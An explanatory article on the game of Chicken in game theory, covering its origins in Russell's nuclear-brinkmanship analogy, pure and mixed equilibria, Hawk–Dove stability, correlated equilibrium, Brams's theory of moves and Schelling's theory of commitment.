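# The Chicken game as a model of conflict: bluffing, commitment and unstable outcomes

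## What is the game of Chicken?

Chicken is a two-player game in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the usual story, two drivers speed toward each other, and each can keep going or swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses and is called a "chicken", slang for a coward. If neither swerves, the cars collide and both drivers may die. Each driver most wants to keep going while the other swerves, but would rather lose than collide. Political scientists use the game to model threats and international crises, especially nuclear ones. Biologists call the same game Hawk–Dove and use it to model two animals competing for food or territory.

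### Where the story comes from

The best-known description of the game is in the philosopher Bertrand Russell's *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959, reissued 2010), which attacks the nuclear policy of both blocs. Two fast cars start from opposite ends of a long straight road, each with the wheels of one side on the white line down the middle. Whoever leaves the line first becomes "an object of contempt". Russell complained that East and West had adopted as policy a sport of "youthful degenerates", who at least risked only their own lives. The American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, called this policy brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to make the other side give way.

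A few years earlier, the film *Rebel Without a Cause* (1955) had shown a similar contest. Two teenagers, Jim Stark and Buzz Gunderson, race stolen cars toward the edge of a cliff, and the first to jump out is the chicken. Buzz's sleeve catches on the door lever and he goes over with the car. In Russell's game, a driver who stays on course is safe as long as the other one swerves. At the cliff, a driver who stays in the car isn't safe whatever the other does, so the contest is about who jumps later. Buzz also dies by accident, a possibility that the plain version of Chicken doesn't include.

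Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) did much to spread the comparison among strategists, found a far older case of Chicken in the chariot race in book 23 of the *Iliad*. Storm water has washed away part of the track, leaving room for only one chariot, and Antilochus drives up beside Menelaus there. Menelaus shouts at him to hold back, but Antilochus whips his horses on as if he had not heard. Menelaus reins in, afraid of a crash that would throw them both, and Antilochus wins a mare. When Menelaus protests, Antilochus gives him the mare rather than lose the older man's goodwill for good, according to the translation on Perseids, an online collection of classical texts.

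None of this involves mathematics. O'Neill's *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990) dates the now-familiar two-by-two table to 1965, when the game theorist and peace activist Anatol Rapoport defined it. The survey also dates Russell's analogy to 1957, two years before the book. O'Neill followed up the citations and found almost no cases of planners deriving nuclear strategy from tables like this one, though many histories of the Cold War say they did. Schelling, Herman Kahn and other strategists did talk about Russell's highway, but as a metaphor.

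### The four outcomes

Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, define a game as any situation in which the outcome depends on more than one actor's choice. The actors are called *players*, and in Chicken they are the two drivers. A *strategy* is a player's plan of action. Each driver has two strategies, Straight (stand firm) and Swerve (give way), so there are four possible outcomes. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player likes an outcome, so a driver who would rather win than tie gets a higher number for winning.

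The simplest payoffs are ranks, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In each cell, the first number is the row driver's payoff and the second is the column driver's.

| | Column driver swerves | Column driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Row driver goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player's payoff is W for winning (going straight while the other swerves), C for compromise (both swerve), L for losing (swerving while the other goes straight) or D for disaster (both go straight and crash). Any two-by-two game in which both players have W > C > L > D is a game of Chicken.

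A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other. If the column driver swerves, the row driver's best response is Straight, since 4 is more than 3. If the column driver goes straight, it is Swerve, since 2 is more than 1. A *dominant strategy* is a best response to everything the other player might do. In bumper cars, for example, driving straight is dominant if both drivers enjoy a bump more than turning away. Neither driver in Chicken has a dominant strategy, because the best response depends on what the other driver does. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* advises a driver in Chicken to do the opposite of what the other driver seems likely to do. That advice is sound, but it doesn't help much when both drivers are trying to follow it.

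A driver who chooses Straight or Swerve for certain is playing a *pure strategy*. In a *mixed strategy*, the driver assigns a probability to each pure strategy and leaves the choice to chance. For example, a driver who rolls a die and goes straight only on a six is playing Straight with probability one-sixth and Swerve with probability five-sixths.

The last basic idea is the *Nash equilibrium*. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines it, under the name "equilibrium point", as a set of strategies, one for each player, such that each player's strategy is optimal against those of the others. For example, two motorists who meet on a country lane and both keep right are in equilibrium, because neither gains by moving left alone. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Chicken has two pure equilibria, in which one driver goes straight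 and the other swerves, and one mixed equilibrium. How stable each of them is depends on what "stable" means. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, though it looks sensible, because each would rather have gone straight given that the other swerved.

### What the ranks settle and what needs numbers

Everything so far except the mixed equilibrium's exact odds follows from how each driver ranks the four outcomes. These rankings determine each driver's best responses and the two pure equilibria, and they rule out a dominant strategy. We only need to compare each driver's own payoffs with each other, not with the other driver's. In 1966, Rapoport and Melvin Guyer sorted all two-by-two games by rank alone and found 78 different ones. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls theirs the definitive classification.

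Ranks carry no information about distance, though. They put the crash below losing, but a scratched door and a funeral would both sit in fourth place. For anything that turns on risk, a player has to weigh *how much* worse one outcome is than another, and that takes numbers. Here is the same game with W = 1, C = 0, L = −1 and D = −10:

| | Column driver swerves | Column driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
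| **Row driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row driver goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A payoff of −10 for a crash means that a driver would be indifferent between a certain compromise and a gamble with ten chances in eleven of winning and one in eleven of crashing, because the gamble's average payoff is (10 × 1 − 10) / 11 = 0, the same as the compromise. Few people would value their own lives so little, but a small number keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

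Suppose the row driver thinks the other will go straight with probability p. Going straight gives a payoff of 1 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, an average of 1 − 11p. Swerving gives 0 if the other driver swerves and −1 if the other goes straight, an average of −p. Going straight has the higher average payoff when 1 − 11p > −p, which means p is below 1/10.

If the crash payoff is −1,000 instead, the ranks don't change, but the same calculation puts the break-even point at one in a thousand. A driver who guesses that the other has a one-in-fifty chance of going straight should go straight in the first game and swerve in the second, even though the two games have identical rank tables.

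The ranks also leave open whether two drivers who meet every day do better by both swerving or by taking turns to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a test for a related game that applies here too. The test compares the compromise payoff with the average of winning and losing. With the numbers above, the average of 1 and −1 is 0, the same as the compromise, so the drivers do equally well either way. If winning were worth 3, the ranks would stay the same, but taking turns would average 1 and beat compromise.

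In a quarrel between governments, an analyst can often justify how each side ranks the possible outcomes, but rarely the exact payoff numbers. It is therefore worth checking whether a conclusion drawn from Chicken depends on the rankings or the numbers.

### How Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the most famous game in the field, and Chicken is a near neighbour. The police hold two partners in crime in separate cells and invite each to give evidence against the other. In W. W. Norton's version, a prisoner who talks while the partner keeps quiet walks free and the partner gets ten years; if both talk, each gets five; if both keep quiet, each gets one. Keeping quiet corresponds to Swerve and talking to Straight, so the same four outcomes can go side by side:

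| Outcome for one player | Rank in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Rank in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Stands firm, the other gives way | 4 | 4 |
| Both give way | 3 | 3 |
| Gives way, the other stands firm | 1 | 2 |
| Both stand firm | 2 | 1 |

Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in the order of the two worst outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, talking is better against a partner who keeps quiet (no prison instead of one year), just as going straight is better against a driver who swerves. Talking is also better against a partner who talks, since five years is better than ten. Talking is therefore dominant, and both prisoners get five years when they could have had one. In Chicken, going straight against a driver who also goes straight leads to the worst outcome, so neither driver has a dominant strategy.

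In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prisoner can ignore what the other player is thinking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument for talking works even if each prisoner knows only his own payoffs. A driver in Chicken has to guess what the other driver will do, because his best move depends on it. Each driver therefore has a reason to influence the other's guess. A driver wins if he convinces the other that he will certainly go straight, whereas a prisoner gains nothing by convincing the other that he will certainly talk, because the other was going to talk anyway. Threats and bluffs are useful in Chicken but not in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a good part of why people who study crises care about Chicken. The political scientist Glenn Snyder built his account of international crises on this contrast in a 1971 article, whose typescript is among the papers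 of *The Deterrence Project*.

Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in that crashing is worse than swerving alone. If the crash in the running example had a payoff of −0.5 instead of −10, it would be better than losing, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. One player can also have the Prisoner's Dilemma preferences while the other does not. Crisis theorists call a player who would rather crash than swerve alone *resolute*, and such a player goes straight whatever the other does. The normal player of Chicken, who would rather swerve, is *irresolute*.

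### What the matrix leaves out

The table's most obvious omission is timing. In the table, both drivers choose once, at the same moment and without seeing the other's choice, whereas Russell's drivers watch each other as the danger grows, and both learn something from every second in which neither swerves. Zagare and Slantchev think this omission most limited the early use of such tables for international politics, because the tables are static and a crisis consists of moves and countermoves.

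The standard Chicken table also leaves out communication, following Nash's assumption that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". Yet W. W. Norton, right after setting out the table, explains that a driver wins by persuading the other, through boasting, a confident manner or her record in earlier contests, that she is the readier of the two to crash. That is probably true of drivers, but the game in the table includes neither communication nor a past in which to earn a reputation. Zagare and Slantchev describe this mismatch between analysts' verbal accounts and their matrices as a persistent problem in the early literature.

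The basic payoff table describes a game of *complete information*, in which all the players know everyone's payoffs. A driver who wonders whether the other driver is resolute or drunk is in a game of *incomplete information*, in which at least one player has private knowledge of his or her own payoffs. This matters for bluffing, because nobody can bluff an opponent who already knows the bluffer's preferences.

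Finally, the table allows no half measures. A real driver can edge a foot off the white line, and a real government can withdraw some of its troops, withdraw them quietly, or trade the withdrawal for something else. Chicken counts all of these as Swerve. The table also has no cell for an accident like the one that killed Buzz Gunderson.

### What the drivers stand to win

The table also omits the reason winning is worth 1 and losing −1. Schelling distinguished three main kinds of contest by what is at stake. In the first, the only stake is reputation. The boys on Russell's road do not want the road itself, and the contest can change only what other people will expect of each boy next time. In the second, the players or the people running the contest have agreed on a prize, such as the loser's car. A chariot race for a mare is much like this. In the third, giving way means giving up the thing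 in dispute, as when two truck drivers, both late for the same ferry, reach a one-lane bridge together, or when two states have troops in the same city.

The kind of stake affects whether anyone can make the game safer by reducing it. Two drivers can renegotiate a prize they agreed on, but not the time lost at the bridge. Reputation is also hard to remove as a stake, even though it exists only in the minds of onlookers. Schelling pointed out that a person who is publicly challenged to play Chicken and declines has already played and lost. Actual crises tend to mix these kinds of stake. A government that gives up territory loses the territory and also worries about who will push it next.

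Russell worried about reputation. He expected that after enough rounds, loss of face would come to seem worse than nuclear annihilation, so L would fall below D in the notation above. Both sides would then be resolute, and the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each drives straight on whatever it expects the other to do.

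## In what sense does Chicken have no stable pure equilibrium?

Chicken has two stable pure equilibria in the usual sense. In each, one driver goes straight, the other swerves, and neither would gain by changing strategy alone. It has no *symmetric* pure equilibrium, meaning one in which both drivers do the same thing, so the compromise in which both swerve isn't an equilibrium. Biologists test stability by checking whether a whole population could settle on one strategy, and neither Straight nor Swerve passes that test. The common statement that Chicken has no stable pure equilibrium is therefore true when nothing distinguishes the drivers, whether in a pair or a population, but false when two drivers know which of them will give way.

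### The four outcomes one by one

To check an outcome, hold one driver's choice fixed and see whether the other would do better by switching. With the running example's payoffs (win 1, compromise 0, lose −1, crash −10), the results are:

| Outcome | Payoffs now (row, column) | Row's payoff if only row switches | Column's payoff if only column switches | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
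| Row straight, column swerves | 1, −1 | 0 | −10 | Yes |
| Row swerves, column straight | −1, 1 | −10 | 0 | Yes |
| Both straight | −10, −10 | −1 | −1 | No |

The last row follows from a general rule in *Explaining the Long Peace* (Zagare, 2018) that an outcome both players rank strictly last can't be a pure equilibrium, because either could escape it by switching. The first row is more awkward because if compromise isn't an equilibrium, as Zagare notes, it is hard to explain why two rational opponents would ever leave each other alone.

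The two lopsided equilibria can hold even when the players have some doubt about each other. Suppose row goes straight and column swerves. Row does best to go straight as long as the chance of column also going straight is below 1/10, the break-even point in the running example. Column does best to swerve as long as the chance of row going straight is above 1/10, and so would still swerve even if column thought there was a 50 percent chance that row would swerve too. Row can tolerate much less doubt, since a 15 percent chance that column goes straight would be enough to make him swerve.

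### Why two equilibria don't tell anyone what to do

Having two equilibria is harmless when the players don't care which one they get, as with the motorists on the country lane, who are equally well off keeping left or keeping right. In Chicken, each driver wants a different equilibrium. The glossary entry *Game of Chicken* notes that both equilibria are Pareto optimal, which means that no other outcome would make one driver better off without making the other worse off. An adviser therefore can't recommend one over the other on the ground that both drivers would benefit.

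If each driver aims for the equilibrium he prefers, they crash. If each concedes, both swerve, and each could have won by driving straight. In his textbook chapter *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, Rasmusen (2005) calls asymmetry the defect of the pure equilibria. He sees no clear way for two identical drivers to agree on which of them will lose, even if they talk beforehand.

Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, objects to the pure equilibria for a different reason. If one government is going to submit and both know it, there was never a crisis to explain. The pure equilibria also exclude the status quo, although he expects that governments will usually avoid such dangerous confrontations altogether.

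A cautious driver might give up on guessing the opponent's move and compare only the worst payoff from each strategy, which is −10 for Straight and −1 for Swerve. Swerve is therefore the *maximin* strategy, the one with the largest minimum payoff. Mixing doesn't improve on it, because a driver who goes straight with probability x gets −1 − 9x against an opponent who goes straight, which is worse than −1 for any x above zero. So the maximin payoff in Chicken is the payoff from backing down, as *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) also states.

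Two cautious drivers both swerve and get 0, which is better than the −1 that each was prepared to accept. But swerving out of caution makes sense only if a driver has no idea what the other will do. A driver who expects the other to swerve gets 1 by going straight. If both drivers think of this, both go straight, so a driver who foresees that should swerve, and so on without end. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the cautious choice is to talk, which is also the dominant one, so two cautious prisoners have no reason to change their minds.

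### The mixed equilibrium

The circle stops if each driver leaves the choice to chance with the right odds. Let q be the probability that the other driver goes straight. Then the average payoffs are:

- Straight: (1 − q)W + qD
- Swerve: (1 − q)C + qL

A driver will mix only if these are equal, since otherwise he would do better to use the higher-paying strategy every time. Setting them equal and collecting terms gives (1 − q)(W − C) = q(L − D), and therefore

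q = (W − C) / ((W − C) + (L − D)).

W − C is what a driver gains by going straight against someone who swerves, and L − D is what he gains by swerving against someone who goes straight. In the running example these gains are 1 and 9, so q is 1/10. If both drivers go straight with probability 1/10, each is indifferent between his two strategies. Neither can gain by changing that probability, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

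The formula also shows when the game is no longer Chicken. If the crash payoff is −0.5, the running example becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma and the formula gives q = 2, which is impossible for a probability. Rasmusen recommends treating such results as a warning that either the arithmetic is wrong or the game has no mixed equilibrium.

If each driver goes straight with probability 1/10, they both swerve 81 percent of the time, each wins 9 percent of the time, and they crash 1 percent of the time. Each driver's wins and losses cancel out, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × (−10) = −0.1. Both would prefer the compromise of swerving, which gives each a payoff of 0, but neither can rely on the other to keep to it.

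Slantchev solves the same game with a crash payoff of −5. In the mixed equilibrium, each side escalates 20 percent of the time, and war follows 4 percent of the time. He thinks this looks much more like a real crisis than the pure equilibria do, because all four outcomes can happen. Neither side escalates in 64 percent of cases. When at least one does, somebody backs down 89 percent of the time and war breaks out 11 percent. He concludes that historians can't take a war both sides regret as proof that either made a mistake, since each may have taken a reasonable gamble and lost. He also warns that the percentages depend on the payoffs, which he chose for illustration.

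### O'Neill's objection

When the crash gets worse for both drivers, each goes straight less often in the mixed equilibrium. If the crash payoff falls from −10 to −100, each goes straight only 1 percent of the time. Both are better off on average because they risk a crash much less often.

The mixed equilibrium gives an odd result when the crash gets worse for only one driver, as Barry O'Neill pointed out in 1992 in an argument Zagare relays. Suppose the row driver has a child in the car, and his crash payoff falls from −10 to −19. Row still goes straight 10 percent of the time, although one would expect him to drive more carefully. In a mixed equilibrium, his odds have to leave *column* indifferent, and column's payoffs haven't changed. Column's odds have to leave row indifferent. If column goes straight, swerving now leaves row better off by 18 rather than 9, so column goes straight with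 probability 1/(1 + 18), or 5.3 percent.

| Crash payoff (row, column) | Row goes straight | Column goes straight | Crash | Expected payoff (row, column) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10, −10 | 10% | 10% | 1% | −0.1, −0.1 |
| −100, −100 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | −0.01, −0.01 |
| −19, −10 | 10% | 5.3% | 0.53% | −0.053, −0.1 |

In the last line, the driver with the child in the car wins 9.5 percent of the time and loses 4.7 percent. Before the child got in, he won and lost equally often. O'Neill, as quoted by Zagare, says the mixed equilibrium prescribes "just the opposite of what one would expect". Zagare concludes that it fails as a guide to what players should do. The same result appears in an exercise suggested in Slantchev's notes, where making war extremely bad for one side leads the other side to back down more often.

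### What defenders of mixed equilibria reply

A simpler objection to mixed strategies is that drivers and governments don't choose at random. Rasmusen doesn't find this compelling, because the model needs only that the choices look random to an observer, even if the player was always sure what he would do. He also offers an interpretation with many players. In Chicken, this would mean that one driver in ten always goes straight and the other nine always swerve, so anyone who meets a stranger from this group faces a 10 percent chance of Straight.

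Rasmusen takes more seriously the objection that each driver in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between his strategies, and so has no particular reason to stick to 10 percent. If he drifts to 11 percent, his own payoff doesn't change, but the other driver's best response becomes Swerve for certain and the equilibrium collapses. The two pure equilibria are less fragile in this respect, because each driver would do worse by deviating. Slantchev replies that no player picks the odds *in order to* make the other indifferent. On this view, the 10 percent describes what a driver must believe about the other to be willing to mix, rather than a policy.

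The economist John Harsanyi published the most careful reply, now known as *purification*, in 1973. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary a little for private reasons. Suppose that swerving lowers each driver's payoff by an extra amount that only he knows, equally likely to be anything between −0.1 and 0.1. A driver goes straight if his amount is high enough and otherwise swerves. The two drivers' cutoffs are consistent with each other at about 0.078, where 10.8 percent of drivers go straight. If the amounts lie between −0.01 and 0.01, the share is 10.1 percent, and it approaches exactly 10 as the range shrinks toward zero. Each driver has a definite reason for what he does, and his choice looks random because the other can't see that reason.

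Purification answers both of these objections but not O'Neill's. If the crash payoff is −19 for row, small private costs lead to the same odd result, with row driving straight about 10 percent of the time and column about 5.3 percent.

If the drivers start at 10 percent each and the child then gets into row's car, row's best response is to swerve for certain, and column's best response to that is to go straight for certain. They arrive at the pure equilibrium in which the more frightened driver loses, as common sense predicted. Rasmusen argues that the mixture is perhaps the best prediction in Chicken because it is symmetric and doesn't require any difference between the players. That argument no longer applies once one driver visibly has more to lose, so O'Neill's example seems to count more against using the mixture for unequal opponents than against equilibrium analysis in general.

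### Hawks, doves and evolutionary stability

Evolutionary biology can study stability without assuming that anyone reasons. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price published a model of fights between animals of the same species, which became the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals compete for something worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury that reduces its payoff by K, while a Dove only makes threatening displays and retreats from a real attack. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get V/2 each on average, and two Hawks get (V − K)/2. If K is greater than V, the payoffs are in the same order as in Chicken. With V = 2 and K = 20, they are 2, 1, 0 and −9, which is the running example with 1 added to every payoff, a change that doesn't affect any choice.

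The payoffs here stand for offspring, so a strategy that earns more becomes more common in the next generation. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if no rare alternative can spread once almost everyone uses it. An alternative fails to spread if it earns less than the common strategy against opponents who use the common strategy, or if it earns the same against them but less against opponents who use the alternative.

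Neither Straight nor Swerve is stable when the whole population plays it. If everyone swerves, a rare animal that goes straight gets 1 while the others get 0, so going straight spreads. If everyone goes straight, a rare swerver gets −1 while the others get −10, so swerving spreads.

Going straight 10 percent of the time does pass the test. Every strategy earns −0.1 against it, so the result depends on the second condition. Against an alternative that goes straight with probability t, the 10 percent mixture earns 10(t − 0.1)² more than the alternative earns against itself, and this difference is positive for every t other than 0.1. *Enhanced Food Availability can Deteriorate Fitness through Excessive Scrounging* (2023) proves that every two-player game with Chicken's order of payoffs has exactly one evolutionarily stable strategy.

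A population in which each player either always goes straight or always swerves also settles at 10 percent going straight. If 5 percent go straight, their average payoff is 0.45 and the swervers' is −0.05, so the share going straight rises. If 20 percent go straight, the averages are −1.2 and −0.2, so that share falls.

All of this assumes that any animal may meet any other and that they cannot tell each other apart. Suppose instead that there are two populations, Reds and Blues, and that Reds only ever meet Blues. If exactly 10 percent of each go straight, nothing changes. But if the share of Reds going straight rises to 11 percent, a Blue's expected payoff is −0.21 for going straight and −0.11 for swerving. The share of Blues going straight then falls below 10 percent, which makes going straight the better choice for Reds, and their share rises further. Eventually all the Reds go straight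 and all the Blues swerve, or the other way round if the first small change favoured the Blues. The mixture, which was the only stable point for one population, is unstable for two, and the two pure equilibria are stable.

A single population can get the same effect if its members notice which role they are in. In a territorial species, one animal is usually the owner and the other is an intruder. If both follow the rule "go straight if you own the place, swerve if you don't", they never crash, and each averages 0 if it is the owner half the time. Against animals that follow the rule, always going straight averages −4.5, always swerving averages −0.5, and the 10 percent mixture averages −0.9, so none of these strategies can spread.

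The rule that the owner stays and the intruder leaves can be stable even if the owner is no stronger and cares no more about the territory. The opposite rule is just as stable, and in one species of spider the occupant leaves when an intruder turns up. So the mathematics explains why some convention should settle these contests, but not why the convention favors the owner in nearly all species.

### Letting an outside signal decide

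Human drivers also have conventions like this, such as a sign at a narrow bridge that gives priority to traffic from one direction. A coin toss can serve the same purpose. If two drivers agree that row goes straight and column swerves on heads, and the reverse on tails, neither wants to disobey after the toss, because both outcomes are Nash equilibria. In the running example, each driver's average payoff is then 0, instead of the −0.1 from mixing independently.

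In 1974, the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that players can sometimes do better still if each of them learns only part of the signal's outcome. The usual illustration is a game of Chicken with W = 7, C = 6, L = 2 and D = 0. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 4.67. A coin toss between the two pure equilibria gives a lower expected payoff of (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5.

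Suppose a referee shuffles three cards. One reads "both swerve", one reads "row straight, column swerve" and one reads "row swerve, column straight". The referee draws a card and privately tells each driver only his own instruction. A driver told to go straight knows that the other has been told to swerve, so he gets 7 if he obeys and 6 if he doesn't. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to swerve or to go straight. He gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average if he obeys and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 if he goes straight. Both drivers therefore obey without being forced to, and each driver's expected payoff is (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5.

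Aumann called this a *correlated equilibrium*. A driver told to swerve can safely obey, and he can't exploit the compromise card because he doesn't know whether the referee has drawn it. The referee can raise the average payoff to 5.25 each by drawing the compromise half the time and each of the other two cards a quarter of the time. That is the best that two obedient drivers can do in this game, because if the referee drew the compromise more often, drivers told to swerve would go straight.

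In the running example, the cards can't improve on the coin's average of 0, but they can produce many more compromises. The referee can have both drivers swerve 9 times in 11 and let each driver win once in 11. The drivers then compromise slightly more often than in the mixed equilibrium and never crash. But both sides must trust the referee to shuffle fairly and keep the messages private, and a government in a crisis may not know anyone it trusts that much.

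### Can far-sighted players keep to the compromise?

Several theorists have looked for a principle that makes compromise stable without a referee. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) sets out one for players in identical positions. Each driver chooses the probability of going straight that would be best if both drivers used it. In the running example, that means always swerving. If winning were worth 3 instead of 1, each would go straight 1 time in 12, because an occasional win for one driver would then be worth the small risk of a crash. The obvious objection is that the drivers still choose separately, so a driver who is sure that the other will swerve can go straight and win without changing the other's choice.

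Steven Brams, a political scientist, changed the rules of play instead. In the *theory of moves*, which he developed with several co-authors from the early 1980s, the players start in one cell of the table and take turns choosing whether to stay or switch strategies. Play ends when a player stays or when play returns to the starting cell, and the players receive only the payoffs in the final cell. Brams called a cell a *non-myopic equilibrium* if neither player would leave it after thinking through the whole chain of moves.

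Suppose both drivers are swerving and row considers going straight.

1. Row goes straight. The payoffs are now 1 for row and −1 for column.
2. Column answers by going straight as well, which puts both at −10.
3. Row, whose turn it is, swerves to get −1 instead of −10. Column now has 1.
4. Column stops there, since swerving as well would bring him back to 0.

If Row breaks the compromise by going straight, Column has good reason to go straight too, because Row would then back off, leaving Column with 1 and Row with −1. Row can see this, so he stays at 0, and the same reasoning applies to Column. Compromise is the only one of the four cells that neither driver would leave. Even a driver who is winning isn't secure, because the loser can go straight and count on the winner to back off.

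The argument assumes that players can move into the crash outcome and then out of it again. With two cars, a crash ends the game, so if row has committed to driving straight, column swerves and row wins. This is why moving first is an advantage in ordinary Chicken. Brams's rules fit disputes, such as trade wars, in which both sides can try a confrontation and call it off before it does much damage.

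The strict order of turns also matters a lot. At the crash, it is row's turn, and if he stays put, the game ends there. Without that rule, both drivers would be at −10, each hoping the other would swerve first, which is the game of Chicken again.

O'Neill was unimpressed by the theory of moves and similar systems that political scientists had invented. In his 1990 survey, he wrote that their inventors were dissatisfied with Nash equilibrium "for the wrong reasons". He thought mainstream game theory could already handle players who switch back and forth between cells, partly through the theory of repeated games.

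The compromise in which both drivers swerve can be stable if Chicken is repeated. Suppose two drivers meet repeatedly and both swerve until one of them goes straight. From then on, the offender always swerves and the other always goes straight. The offender gains 1 once and then loses 1 at every later meeting, so breaking the compromise brings no net gain if the chance of another meeting is always at least one half. The punishment is believable because it repeats one of the two pure equilibria, which neither driver would want to depart from. O'Neill doubted that this reasoning applies to international crises. The issues differ from one crisis to the next, officials come and go, and nobody can carry out the ultimate threat twice.

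## How can giving up a choice win the game, and what if both sides do it?

A driver who visibly can't swerve wins at Chicken, because the other driver then has to choose between losing and crashing. Having fewer options is usually a handicap, but in Chicken it can decide which of the two pure equilibria the drivers reach. This works only if the other driver sees the commitment in time and can still turn. If both drivers try it, both may end up unable to swerve, and then they crash.

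### The power to bind oneself

The general argument comes from Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which he reprinted as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of his first examples is two dynamite trucks that meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver would rather back up than stay there forever, and each knows this about the other. The drivers can't settle who backs up by reasoning about each other's reasoning, because each concedes only if he expects the other not to. Schelling's solution was "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

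His main illustration is a house sale. The seller knows the buyer would pay up to $20,000, so the buyer gains nothing by insisting that his limit is $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would rather walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer isn't bluffing, because the bet has made his stated limit true.

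Negotiators can gain in a similar way by having less authority. Union officials can stir up their members before wage talks until the officials couldn't settle for less than $2 an hour even if they wanted to. American negotiators can arrive with limits that Congress has set by law and can't change during the talks because it won't be in session.

These negotiators can still physically give way, but the penalty for doing so is too large. A large enough penalty works just as well in Chicken. In the running example (win 1, compromise 0, lose −1, crash −10), a driver who has staked more than 9 on not swerving would rather crash than swerve alone. The stake turns an irresolute driver into a resolute one. Schelling suggested in a footnote that the right of way may go to whichever driver first becomes fully and visibly insured against accidents. The other driver can't copy him, because no company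 will insure a second driver once the first has his policy.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though not the book itself. He then spent five years working on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. Fontaine, a historian of economics, connects the essay to the question that dominated policy discussions in the mid-1950s, how the United States could show its commitment to the "free world". Myerson (2009), a game theorist, credits Schelling's emphasis on information and commitment with helping non-cooperative game theory grow later.

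### Commitments, threats, warnings and promises

A commitment is an act a player takes before the other side chooses that removes the player's own option to swerve or makes swerving much worse for that player. A threat is a declared intention to do harm if the other side doesn't comply. Threats are easy to make, so a threat without a commitment behind it may be worth very little.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished threats from warnings. If I say I will do something unless you give way, it is a warning if doing it would hurt only you, and a threat if it would hurt us both. A resolute driver who announces that he won't swerve is giving a warning, because he prefers crashing to losing. An irresolute driver who makes the same announcement is making a threat. Since the words are the same, the other driver has to work out which kind of driver he is facing.

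Schelling pointed out that the irresolute driver is in an odd position. This driver doesn't want to carry out the threat to go straight, either before or after the other driver decides, but does want to be *bound* to carry it out, since "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". The more certain a crash would be if the other driver went straight, the less likely it is to happen.

A promise is also a commitment, made to the person it benefits. Schelling's example is a company's legal "right" to be sued. Although no company wants to be sued, nobody would lend to one that couldn't be. In Chicken, the useful promise is "if you swerve, I will swerve too". The driver who makes it has a reason to break it, because both drivers swerving isn't an equilibrium.

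Throwing away the steering wheel is an unconditional commitment, because the driver goes straight whatever the other does. Threats and promises are conditional rules for responding to the other driver's move, so they make sense only if somebody moves first.

### Chicken in turns

Suppose row chooses first and column sees the choice before making his own. Column's best response is to do the opposite of what row did. Row can therefore predict that going straight will bring him 1 and swerving −1, so he goes straight and wins. Reasoning from the last move back to the first is called *backward induction*.

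A strategy for column is now a complete plan, with an answer to each of row's possible moves. There are four such plans.

| Column's plan | Row gets if he goes straight | Row gets if he swerves | Row's best move | Result (row, column) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 1 | 0 | Straight | 1, −1 |
| Always go straight | −10 | −1 | Swerve | −1, 1 |
| Do the opposite of row | 1 | −1 | Straight | 1, −1 |
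| Do the same as row | −10 | 0 | Swerve | 0, 0 |

The first three plans, each paired with row's best move, are Nash equilibria. In the second, column wins even though he moves last. He declares that he will go straight whatever row does, row believes him and swerves, and neither driver could do better by changing only his own plan. Because row swerves, column never has to carry out his threat to crash, so making it does him no harm.

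But if row ignored the declaration and went straight, column would have to choose between −10 and −1, and he would swerve. The Nash test misses this because it only checks whether a plan is worth changing given what row actually does. *Subgame perfection*, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, is a stricter test. A *subgame* is the rest of the game from any point where both players know what has happened so far. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, every planned move would still be worth making when its turn came, even at points the players never expect to reach.

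"Always go straight" fails this test because column would do better to swerve once row had gone straight. "Always swerve" also fails, because if row swerved, column could win by going straight. Only "do the opposite of row" passes, and it lets row win by going straight first. Chicken therefore has only one pure equilibrium that passes this test when the order of moves is fixed and visible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the order makes no difference, because each player does better by talking whatever the other does. If states could gain from moving first as row does in Chicken, each would have a reason to attack preventively, and critics have objected to the model on these grounds.

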